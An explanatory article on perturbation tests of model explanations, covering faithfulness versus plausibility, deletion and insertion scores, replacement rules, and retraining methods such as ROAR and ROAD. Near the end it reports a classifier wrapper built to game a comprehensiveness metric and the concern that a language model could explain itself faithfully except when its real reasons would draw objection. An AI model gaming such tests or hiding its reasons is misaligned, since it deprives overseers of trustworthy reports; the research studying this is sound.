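# Perturbation Tests of Model Explanations in Offline Evaluation

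## What does it mean to test an explanation by perturbation?

People act on the diagnoses, loan decisions and legal answers that machine-learning models produce. The calculation behind such an output can involve billions of numbers, and nobody can tell directly from those numbers why the model gave that output. Researchers have therefore developed ways to produce an *explanation*, which here means any account of why a model gave an output. Explanations can be wrong about the model. A perturbation test looks for such errors by making a controlled change, or *perturbation*, to the input, the explanation's text or the model, and comparing the result with what the explanation implies.

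### Kinds of explanation

A *feature attribution* scores each part of the input for its importance to the output. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. "Sneeze" and "headache" get scores in favour of the prediction, and "no fatigue" gets a score against it. Highlighted input is coarser, marking the important parts without scoring them. In an example from *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024), a language model labels the review "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative and highlights "boring".

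A language model can also write reasons for its own answer, before or after giving it, and these reasons are called a *self-explanation*. In an example from *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence* (Kim, Kim and Goebel, 2026), a medical model had to choose a treatment for a cancer patient whose pain persisted despite morphine. It picked the option that added amitriptyline or gabapentin, and wrote that the symptoms suggested nerve pain, which those drugs treat. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. For example, when asked how many apples John has left if he starts with 5 and gives away 2, the model first writes that 5 − 2 = 3 and then answers "3". The order matters for testing because only text written before the answer can influence it.

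Three ways of computing feature attributions will come up repeatedly:

- **LIME** makes many copies of an input with randomly chosen words missing, or patches of an image greyed out, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The coefficients of the formula are the scores.
- **SHAP** estimates Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. To score one feature, it considers subsets of the other features, measures how much the output changes when the feature joins each subset, and takes a weighted average of those changes. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice SHAP usually works from a sample of them.
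- **Gradient attribution** calculates the gradient of the output with respect to the input, as *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) puts it: how fast the output would move if each input value changed very slightly. It needs no altered inputs, though it does need access to the model's internals.

These methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). The survey traces much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as what stands in for an "absent" feature. A doctor with two different feature rankings for one patient cannot tell by looking at them which one describes the model, if either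 does.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, and later work relies on this distinction. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing it is to people, whether or not it is faithful.

Agarwal and colleagues use an imagined case to show how an explanation's plausibility can differ from its faithfulness. A language model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and writes that it relied on white blood cell count and serotonin level. The physician finds this medically sensible and accepts the prediction. If the prediction really depends on the number of days since the last visit and the weekday of the appointment, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. If the model had cited the weekday instead,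 its explanation would have been faithful but quite implausible, and the physician would have had good reason to reject the prediction.

People can't reliably judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misdescribed the model.

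A plausible explanation can be more useful than a faithful one. A student who asks for the value of 5! is better served by 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 than by a true account of how a language model retrieves "120". But language models produce plausible explanations easily. Agarwal and colleagues argue that training on human text and then on human ratings rewards convincing answers by default. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call self-explanations highly plausible but "questionably faithful", and they doubt that the usual perturbation tests can show whether these explanations are faithful.

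Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation shorter than the model itself leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg think the useful question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input. Nobody can directly observe a model's reasons and compare them with the explanation, so researchers have to use proxies, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses. Perturbation tests are one family of these proxies.

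### Why explanations need a test of their own

*Offline evaluation* means testing a fixed model on stored data before release. Live testing, in which a team releases the model to some users and watches what happens, can measure things that stored data cannot, such as whether people come back to a product. It also uses the inputs people really send, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that such real-world data often differ significantly from stored data. Offline evaluation suits perturbation tests because a team can run one input hundreds of times, with a different word missing each time, and a bad result harms nobody. The team can also set a *release gate*, a rule that blocks the release of a model version when a test result crosses a set limit.

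Most offline evaluation measures accuracy, but a model can be accurate for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. According to LIME, it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation exposed a problem that the accuracy figure did not reveal. An unfaithful explanation of the same classifier, such as one that highlighted "God" and "church", would have hidden it.

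Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, can weaken a model's explanations without lowering its accuracy. In recent work, Kim and colleagues compressed four medical and general-purpose language models to four bits per number. To test whether a model's written reasons still supported its answer, they removed any direct mention of the chosen option from the reasons and asked the same model to recover its answer from the question, the options and the remaining text. On the MedExpQA question set, average accuracy rose from 31.80% to 36.80% after compression, while the share of recovered answers fell from 90.40% to 56.54%. A release check based only on accuracy would have missed this fall. On the study's two other question sets, the share fell by only two to four percentage points. The test measures whether the reasons support an answer, which is a weaker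 property than having produced it.

A more direct test of faithfulness found milder effects. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reports that an average of 8.47% of self-explanations went from faithful to unfaithful across five quantization methods, while 4.67% went the other way. Under the harshest method, 16.88% became unfaithful.

However, a changed explanation is not always a worse one. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) quantized five image classifiers, which largely kept their accuracy, and compared the LIME maps from before and after. DenseNet161's maps stayed almost identical at eight bits, with a correlation of 0.987, but the correlation for EfficientNet-B0 was 0.228. Even so, EfficientNet-B0's new maps did about as well as its old ones when the researchers removed and restored the regions that each map ranked highest.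 Perhaps the compressed network relied on different regions, and the new maps correctly identified them. Checking this requires testing each map against its own model, because comparing the maps with each other shows only how much they differ.

### The basic logic

An explanation of a model's output implies how the output should change when the input changes. If "Posting" was the main reason a classifier labeled a post as atheism, then deleting "Posting" should weaken that prediction, and deleting a word with a score near zero should barely change it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe heat-maps (attributions drawn over the input) as claims about which parts of the input matter more, and the deletions as "stress tests" of those claims. Turning the size of the change into a score requires further choices, which the next section covers.

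Written reasons also imply things, including through what they leave out. The epilepsy model's explanation included only two blood measurements, so an evaluator can keep those values the same, move the appointment from Tuesday to Friday and run the model again. If the predicted risk jumps, the explanation omitted something that mattered.

Perturbation counts as a test because the explanation can fail it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states this condition explicitly, since almost anything would count as an explanation if the check could not refute it. Passing is weaker evidence than failing seems to be, because an evaluator can try only some of the possible changes. But a failure does not necessarily mean the explanation is wrong, because the prediction also depends on an assumption about the model. Deletion tests usually assume that the parts of an input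 contribute independently. If a post contains both "Posting" and "Host", and either word is enough for the classifier to reach its decision, deleting "Posting" changes nothing even though the classifier used it.

### Three things to change

One way to test an explanation is to change the model's input. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a language model judged whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. When "plausible" and "implausible" were swapped between options A and B, the model still chose B, which reversed its verdict, and it wrote new reasons to match.

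A perturbation test can change the explanation's text. Lanham and colleagues had a language model write a mistake into a chain of thought to see whether the answer would change. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) adopts their method.

An evaluator can perturb the model by replacing its trained weights with random numbers, then compute the explanation again. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes this check as a way to verify that explanations are sensitive to the model's parameters.

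What the evaluator checks depends on what was perturbed. After changing the input or the chain of thought, the evaluator checks the model's answer, and often any new reasons it gives. After randomizing the weights, the evaluator checks the explanation, which should change because the model it described no longer exists. An edge detector's output would not change, because it traces the outlines of objects in a photograph without using any classifier. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses it as an example of a plausible "explanation" that can have nothing to do with how the model predicts.

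Editing the explanation's text makes sense only when the model reads that text before answering, which in practice means chains of thought. Randomizing weights requires access to them. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* points out a weakness in tests that change the input or the weights. Their evidence comes from an altered input or model, but the explanation was about the original input and the model actually in use.

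### When the same perturbation makes and tests the explanation

Perturbation has two jobs in this field, and it is easy to confuse them. LIME uses it to *produce* an explanation, and so does occlusion, which is simpler still. In the version that *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses as a benchmark, occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and takes the resulting change in output as that feature's score:

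score of feature *i* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *x<sub>i</sub>* set to 0)

where *f*(*x*) is the model's output for input *x*. A deletion test also removes features and watches the output, this time in order to *check* an explanation. Both need a *replacement rule*, meaning what is put in place of removed input: nothing, a fixed value, noise, or realistic content.

If occlusion and the test replace features in the same way, the test partly repeats the measurement that produced the scores. For example, if both replace features with zero, occlusion gives the top rank to the feature that lowers the output most when set to zero. A test that starts by setting that feature to zero will find the same drop, and no other ranking can produce a larger one at that step.

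A drop in the model's output may have little to do with the feature that was removed. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a photograph shows a dog. Covering a stretch of fence with a grey square cuts this to 50%, because the classifier responds to the square as it would to a road sign. Painting realistic grass over the fence instead leaves the confidence at 90%. The grey square creates an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike those the model was trained on, and the model's output on such inputs may change for reasons unrelated to the explanation. An explanation method that covers regions with grey squares would rank the fence as the most important feature, and a test that also uses grey squares would confirm that ranking. A test would need a different replacement rule to reveal the mistake.

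In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) measured the benefit of using the same replacement rule in the explanation and the test, which they call "an inherent advantage", for image classifiers. They computed Shapley values under four replacement rules and tested each version under all four. On their main score, where a random explanation gets 0 and the best possible gets 1, the matching version came first in three of the four tests and lost the fourth by 0.0015. When the test filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed in the same way scored 0.47, and those computed with a constant average colour scored 0.40. Matching did not determine which method ranked first in this experiment, because even the mismatched Shapley values beat the best other method, which scored 0.35.

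The remedy is to choose the replacement rule for making explanations separately from the one for testing them. *BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022) varied the two sets of replacement values independently across 1,350 experiments on tabular data. It also removed features in random order for comparison. This is a form of *random control*, which runs the same test on an equal number of randomly chosen features to measure the score expected by chance. An explanation's *win rate* is the share of random controls it beats. A high win rate does not rule out circularity, because random features gain nothing from a shared replacement rule. An occlusion ranking could therefore beat them partly because it came from the same perturbation as the test.

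## How does removing input turn into a score?

Deleting one feature tests only the importance an attribution assigns to that feature. To test the whole ranking, an evaluator removes features one after another in order of assigned importance, runs the model after each removal, and averages the changes in its output.

Suppose a loan model predicts that an applicant has a 0.70 risk of default. An attribution ranks the five features behind that prediction: missed payments, debt, income, years in the job and years at the address. An evaluator removes them in that order, then restores them all and removes them in reverse.

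| Features removed | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Least important first | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Both rows end at 0.25, the risk the model predicts with no information about the applicant. If the ranking is right, the risk should fall early in the first row and late in the second, which it does.

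### Averaging the drops

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced the *area over the perturbation curve*, which is the average drop in output across the steps. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, write it like this for *N* features:

mean drop = (1/*N*) × Σ<sub>*k*=1…*N*</sub> [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the first *k* features)]

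Removing features from most to least important gives drops of 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.42 and 0.45. Their mean is 0.374, and higher is better. Removing them from least to most important gives drops of 0.01, 0.04, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45. Their mean is 0.160, and lower is better. Subtracting the second mean from the first gives 0.214, the *area between the curves*. A random ranking scores zero on average, because reversing a random order produces another random order, so this difference is easier to interpret than either mean alone.

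The original formula also counts the starting point, where the drop is zero, and divides by *N* + 1. That changes 0.374 to 0.312 and the gap to 0.178, although the model and the attribution are the same. A reader can't compare scores from two papers without checking which average each one uses.

Samek and colleagues tried the method on photographs. They filled squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, starting with the highest-ranked, and stopped after 100 squares, about 16% of the image. Their own attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the network and divides it among the pixels. It had the largest area on all three image collections. On one collection, ranking by gradient did worse than a random order. Stopping this early tests only the top of the ranking. If the loan test stopped after two features, the mean drop would be 0.30 regardless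 of the order of the other three.

*Deletion* and *insertion* scores measure the height of the curves instead of the drop. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, give the standard formulas:

deletion = (1/*N*) × Σ<sub>*k*=1…*N*</sub> *f*(*x* without the first *k* features)

insertion = (1/*N*) × Σ<sub>*k*=1…*N*</sub> *f*(only the first *k* features of *x*)

For the loan, the deletion score is 0.326 (lower is better), which is 0.70 minus the mean drop of 0.374. Insertion starts from an empty application and adds features in order of importance, beginning with missed payments and then debt. The risk rises from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.66, 0.69 and finally 0.70, and the mean of these values is the insertion score, 0.630 (higher is better). These are the least-important-first figures in reverse order, because keeping the top two features is the same as removing the bottom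 three. The German research centre DFKI notes this equivalence in its catalogue of explanation metrics. The equivalence holds only if both tests replace removed input with the same thing, but many image studies use black for deletion and a blur for insertion.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Some explanations only highlight part of the input and give no ranking to follow. For these, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed two scores that need just one removal each:

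comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the highlighted part)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(only the highlighted part)

Suppose the explanation highlights missed payments and debt. Removing them lowers the risk from 0.70 to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.35. Keeping only those two gives a risk of 0.60, so sufficiency is 0.10. Lower sufficiency is better, despite the name, because it means the highlighted part alone nearly reproduces the output. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign so that higher is better, and the sign convention is therefore another thing to check before comparing papers.

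Neither score makes sense without a limit on the explanation's length. An explanation that highlights all five features gets the largest comprehensiveness in the table, 0.45, and a perfect sufficiency of 0, without showing which features mattered. Evaluators therefore fix the size of the highlight or average over several sizes. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) averages sufficiency over highlights that keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, average over every possible size. Comprehensiveness then becomes the mean drop when features are removed from most to least important, and sufficiency becomes the mean drop when they are removed in the opposite order.

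### Redundant features

Removing features one at a time fails when either of two features is enough to keep the output the same, as with "Posting" and "Host". Suppose a simpler loan model outputs a risk equal to the larger of two numbers, one from credit bureau A and one from bureau B. The applicant's postcode has no effect. If both numbers are 0.70, removing either one leaves the risk at 0.70, and removing both takes it to 0. Occlusion gives all three features a score of zero, so its scores don't distinguish the bureaus' numbers from the postcode.

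Removing features cumulatively helps, though how much depends on the direction:

| Ranking | Mean drop, most important first | Mean drop, least important first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau A, bureau B, postcode | 0.467 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| Bureau A, postcode, bureau B | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0 |
| Postcode, bureau A, bureau B | 0.233 | 0.467 | −0.233 |

Only the gap between the two tests' scores distinguishes all three rankings. The most-important-first test separates the ranking with both bureaus on top from the other two, but gives those two the same score, even though one of them puts the useless postcode first. The least-important-first test separates the ranking that puts the postcode first, but gives the same score to the ranking that names both bureaus and the ranking that names one.

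Highlights have the same problem. A highlight that contains only bureau A's number has a sufficiency of 0, the best possible, and a comprehensiveness of 0, the worst possible. Both results are correct because that number is enough to produce the output, but removing it doesn't change the output.

### Comparing different models

The raw mean drop can't show a team whether a new model version's explanations have become less faithful, because it also depends on how the model combines its inputs. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models of four features. The first has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second has 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both output 1.0 when every feature equals 1, and the weights themselves are an exactly correct attribution for each model. The mean drop is 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second because the second relies on fewer features. Redundancy lowers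 the maximum score further. In a model built from "either of these two is enough" rules, no ranking could score above 0.6, while in a matching model built from "both are needed" rules, the best ranking scored 0.925.

The ceilings differ between real networks too. On one dataset, the best achievable score averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score between the worst and best that any ranking could reach for that model and input:

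normalized score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Both linear models then score 1. Finding the limits exactly means trying every order, which is easy for the loan's five features (120 orders) but impractical for a page of text. For longer inputs, a search that keeps only the most promising partial orders approximates the limits. Without a correction like this, a release gate set at a fixed mean drop could block a new version only because it spreads its reliance over more features.

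### Testing the size of the scores

All the tests above depend only on the order of the features. Consider two attributions for the loan, in the usual order of features:

- **Steep:** 0.25, 0.10, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01
- **Flat:** 0.12, 0.10, 0.09, 0.08, 0.06

The two explanations rank the features identically, so they get the same mean drops, gap, comprehensiveness, and sufficiency. Each also adds up to 0.45, the total drop from 0.70 to 0.25. Sarpong and Commey call this property completeness, and many attribution methods guarantee it. But a loan officer would interpret the two explanations quite differently, since only the first makes missed payments dominant.

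To tell them apart, an evaluator can remove many random subsets of features and compare the output change with the total score of the removed features. *Faithfulness correlation* does this with a correlation coefficient:

faithfulness correlation = correlation, over random subsets *S*, between Σ<sub>*i* in *S*</sub> *a<sub>i</sub>* and *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *S*)

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the score of feature *i*. *Infidelity*, which DFKI traces to Yeh and colleagues in 2019, takes the average squared difference instead. Its general form allows any random change to the input and scales the attribution by the size of the change. When the change is a removal, and each score stands for a feature's whole contribution, it reduces to:

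infidelity = average over *S* of [Σ<sub>*i* in *S*</sub> *a<sub>i</sub>* − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *S*))]²

The table of loan results already contains two pairs of features. Removing missed payments and debt lowers the risk by 0.35, and their scores total 0.35 in the steep attribution and 0.22 in the flat one. Removing the two least important features lowers the risk by 0.04, and their scores total 0.04 in the steep attribution and 0.14 in the flat one. If the steep scores also match the other eight pairs, their infidelity is zero, while the flat scores are off by about 0.08 on a typical pair. Faithfulness correlation penalizes the flat attribution much less. It still gets 0.92, because its totals rise and fall with the true changes even though they are the wrong size. Doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged but make infidelity worse.

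Redundant inputs also cause problems for infidelity. In the two-bureau model, removing A or B alone doesn't change the output, but removing both changes it by 0.70. No pair of scores can add up to the correct change in all three cases. The best compromise is 0.233 for each bureau, which is off by 0.233 in every case. A bad infidelity score can therefore mean that the attribution is wrong, or that no list of separate scores could describe the model.

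Using the size of the scores can also introduce a bias. Some tests for language models remove words at random, with probabilities set by the attribution scores, and measure how far the model's probabilities for the next word shift. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method with larger scores on average keeps more words in the sufficiency test and removes more in the comprehensiveness test. It can therefore look better on both tests without identifying the important words any better. They fix this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words.

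### Probabilities and decisions

A lender might care less about the applicant's risk than about whether the application succeeds. Removing missed payments lowers the risk from 0.70 to 0.45, which turns a refusal into an approval if the cutoff is 0.5. Some papers therefore score an explanation by the share of inputs whose decision changes when an evaluator removes the top feature, or by the fraction of features the evaluator must remove before the decision changes (one in five here).

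Counting changed decisions instead of averaging the drop in risk can reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose two more applicants have risks of 0.55 and 0.95. Removing method A's top feature lowers their risks to 0.45 and 0.90, and removing method B's lowers them to 0.52 and 0.55. Method B produces the larger average drop, 0.215 against 0.075, but only method A changes a decision. Counting changed decisions gives most of the weight to borderline cases, where a small drop can change the decision, and it can miss a large effect on a confident prediction.

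Zhou and Shah's comparison of five attribution methods on a film-review classifier includes a reversal of this sort. Occlusion ranked first by how often removing the top word changed the decision (26.4% of reviews), but fourth on comprehensiveness. The cause seems to be the removal of several words at once, since occlusion scores each word on its own. The switch between decisions and probabilities is a less likely cause, because the five methods ranked in exactly the same order as on comprehensiveness when Zhou and Shah counted how many words had to be removed before the decision changed.

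### When the score becomes the target

If comprehensiveness measures how good an explanation is, we can search directly for the ranking that maximizes it. Zhou and Shah searched for the ranking that scores best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency combined. Their search builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. It reached an average comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, the best of the five ordinary methods, and 0.218 for a random ranking.

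Optimizing for a measure tends to make it a worse measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Zhou and Shah found only mild signs of this. Their optimized ranking also needed the fewest removals to change a decision, and it kept its lead after they added noise to the ranks. It did less well in a test where they knew the right answer. They gave reviews random labels, inserted a sentence that matched each label, and trained a classifier on the result, so that it had to rely on the inserted text. The optimized ranking put 67% of the inserted words at the top, compared with 72% for LIME and occlusion and 70% for plain gradients, which had come last on comprehensiveness. In a variant where only one of the two labels had an inserted sentence, the optimized ranking led with 92%.

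*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) applies the same idea to image classifiers. It trains a second network to score every pixel, leaving the classifier unchanged. Each training step keeps a random number of the top-scoring pixels, fills the rest with black, blur or noise, and adjusts the scoring network to keep the classifier's probability for its original answer high. Because the number of pixels is random, this amounts to maximizing the area under the insertion curve. Once trained, the scoring network explains an image in a few milliseconds.

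The new network's insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE, an older method that tries thousands of random masks on each image. The network ranked first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.395 and RISE scored 0.532. Møller and colleagues suspect this is because it predicts the important pixels from its training, without testing the prediction on the classifier for the image at hand. So even direct optimization doesn't guarantee a high score on new inputs.

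When it does succeed, the score mostly shows that the training worked. The top-ranked pixels do preserve the classifier's answer when the rest of the picture is black or blurred. But the network was trained to find pixels with that property, so finding them is weak evidence that the classifier relied on them in the intact photograph. Tests that the training didn't target provide better evidence. Møller and colleagues randomized the classifier's weights and found that the new attributions barely correlated with the old ones (rank correlation 0.051), which makes it unlikely that their network just traces objects. They also report that removing 16.8% of an image in the network's order was enough to change ResNet50's answer, against 24.2% for RISE, but this is weaker evidence because the test is nearly the same as the one they trained on.

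In April 2026, Schinagl and colleagues trained a similar network on both curves. They warn that optimizing single pixels can exploit fine-grained weaknesses of the classifier, so they rank blocks of pixels during training to reduce the risk. With a few extra training steps on each test image, their method had the best insertion-minus-deletion score on a vision transformer, 0.527 against 0.496 for the runner-up. It came third on a measure they had not trained for, the share of images on which the classifier's confidence rose after they used the attribution to mask the background.

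Optimizing the model is more troubling than optimizing the explanation. Hsia and colleagues wrapped a text classifier in a program that detects whether words have been cut from a document. The program passes normal documents to the classifier, but if the highlighted words are missing, it assigns almost no confidence to the original answer. Comprehensiveness on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions and explanations for normal reviews stayed the same. Even randomly chosen highlights scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME on the unwrapped classifier.

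That wrapper was deliberate, but training a model on its faithfulness score might produce something similar by accident. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) raises this concern about self-explanations. A language model trained for both faithfulness and human approval could learn to explain itself faithfully except when people would object to its real reasons.

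## How much does the result depend on what replaces the removed input?

In the dog photograph example, a grey square over the fence lowered the classifier's confidence without hiding any evidence. Any replacement can have this effect, because the altered input may be out-of-distribution.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network, trained from scratch on photographs with 90% of their pixels replaced in this way, reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for most of the original accuracy,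 but the original network couldn't use it because it had never seen such pictures.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* objects that, for one trained model, the cause of the drop is clear, because the evaluator replaced some features and the output changed. On this view, the problem is what determines the model's output for an unfamiliar input. Suppose a model classifies single words as positive or negative, and an evaluator tests a word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder token. The placeholder never appeared while the model was learning the task, so the model's output for it depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. If "great" scores 0.95 in two training runs, but the placeholder scores 0.30 in one and 0.80 in the other, the importance of "great" is 0.65 in the first run and 0.15 in the second,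 even though both runs taught the model the same thing about "great". People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned, but here it mostly reflects chance.

### Fixed values, noise and blur

Early tests replaced the removed input with black pixels, an average colour, random noise or blur. These replacements take almost no compute, but each relies on an assumption about what "absent" means. Suppose a lender's risk score is 0.1 × missed payments + 0.3 × debt, and an applicant has five missed payments and one unit of debt. Setting missed payments to zero changes the score by 0.5, and setting debt to zero changes it by 0.3. Adding a random amount between 0 and 1 instead changes the score by 0.05 for missed payments and 0.15 for debt, on average. Switching from zeros to random noise therefore makes debt matter more than missed payments, even in a model simple enough for anyone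 to read.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, analysed how the replacement affects deletion scores for all linear models. If removed features are set to zero, methods that rank features by weight times value, as occlusion does, get the best scores. If the test adds noise instead, a feature's effect depends only on its weight, and they conclude that plain gradients are best. Their proof leaves out a condition. Gradients are best only if the test measures the size of the output change in either direction, because noise between 0 and 1 raises the output when a weight is positive.

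Both rankings describe the lender's formula correctly. Weight times value shows how much the applicant's figures contribute compared with zero, while the weight alone shows how sensitive the score is to a small change. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, found that a test which replaced features with fixed values rated the gradient barely above random scores, even for linear models, where the gradient correctly describes local behaviour. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation describes something other than what the test measures.

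The effects are harder to derive for deep networks, so Picard and colleagues measured them by comparing more than 15 attribution methods on one image classifier. The deletion ranking changed a great deal with the filler. The insertion ranking was steadier, but its steadiness was misleading. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of filler, and 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, so methods that quickly moved the image out of that state did well with any filler. Blücher and colleagues had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a more consistent measure, but when Picard and colleagues tried this with ten fillers, the results still depended on the filler.

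Picard and colleagues also found a trade-off, because the fillers that removed the most information, judged by how far the classifier's output scores fell, also moved images furthest from the nearest training example in the network's representation. The classifier still confidently labeled many images made only of filler. They therefore searched for an image that brings the network's next-to-last layer to zero and used it as filler. This gave a better trade-off, but every network needs its own image and the search may not find the best one.

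### Retraining on reduced data

Hooker and colleagues' remedy was ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If the top-ranked pixels were the informative ones, accuracy should be low even though the network was trained on altered images.

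One test used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information, and a ranking that deliberately put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so a completely wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

On photographs, plain gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels. Neither did integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one, nor SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for many noisy copies of an image. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

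ROAR takes a lot of computation. The study created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. ROAR also measures a different network from the one that produced the explanations. If the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting", a retrained one can use "Host" instead and keep its accuracy, so a correct explanation gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues tested several levels of removal because accuracy should fall sharply once all the redundant features are gone. DFKI's catalogue adds that retraining tests evaluate an attribution method on average, not the explanation of a single case. ROAR could therefore help a bank choose an attribution method, but it couldn't show whether the explanation of one applicant's refusal was right.

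### Leaks through the shape of the gap

Retraining also introduced a confound. Suppose a network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and an attribution correctly marks the object. The evaluator paints the marked pixels grey, which leaves a grey patch where the object was in every picture. A retrained network can use the patch's position to tell left from right, so accuracy stays high and the correct attribution gets a bad score.

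Rong, Leemann and colleagues gave this example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) and measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, which are black-and-white maps that show only which pixels an attribution method selected. For one attribution method, the network named the right class almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full photographs.

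They describe the leak with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(*x*′; *C*) = I(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + I(*C*; *M*) − I(*C*; *M* | *x*′)

Here *C* is the class, *M* is the mask and *x*′ is the altered image. The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The test should measure only I(*C*; *x*′ | *M*), which is what the altered image adds about the class once the mask is known. I(*C*; *M*) is the leak, the information about the class in the mask alone. I(*C*; *M* | *x*′) is what the mask would still add once the altered image is known, and it is subtracted from the leak. With grey filler, anyone can read the mask off the image, so this last term is zero and the left side includes the whole leak.

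Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills in the removed pixels in a way that hides where they were. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Some neighbours are missing too, so ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise, because a network could learn to recognise exact averages.

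This filler made the results much more consistent. With fixed filler, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods, with a rank correlation of −0.01. The new filler raised this to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also nearly matched, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. When the most important pixels were removed first, switching to the new filler moved a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients from last to first among four related methods.

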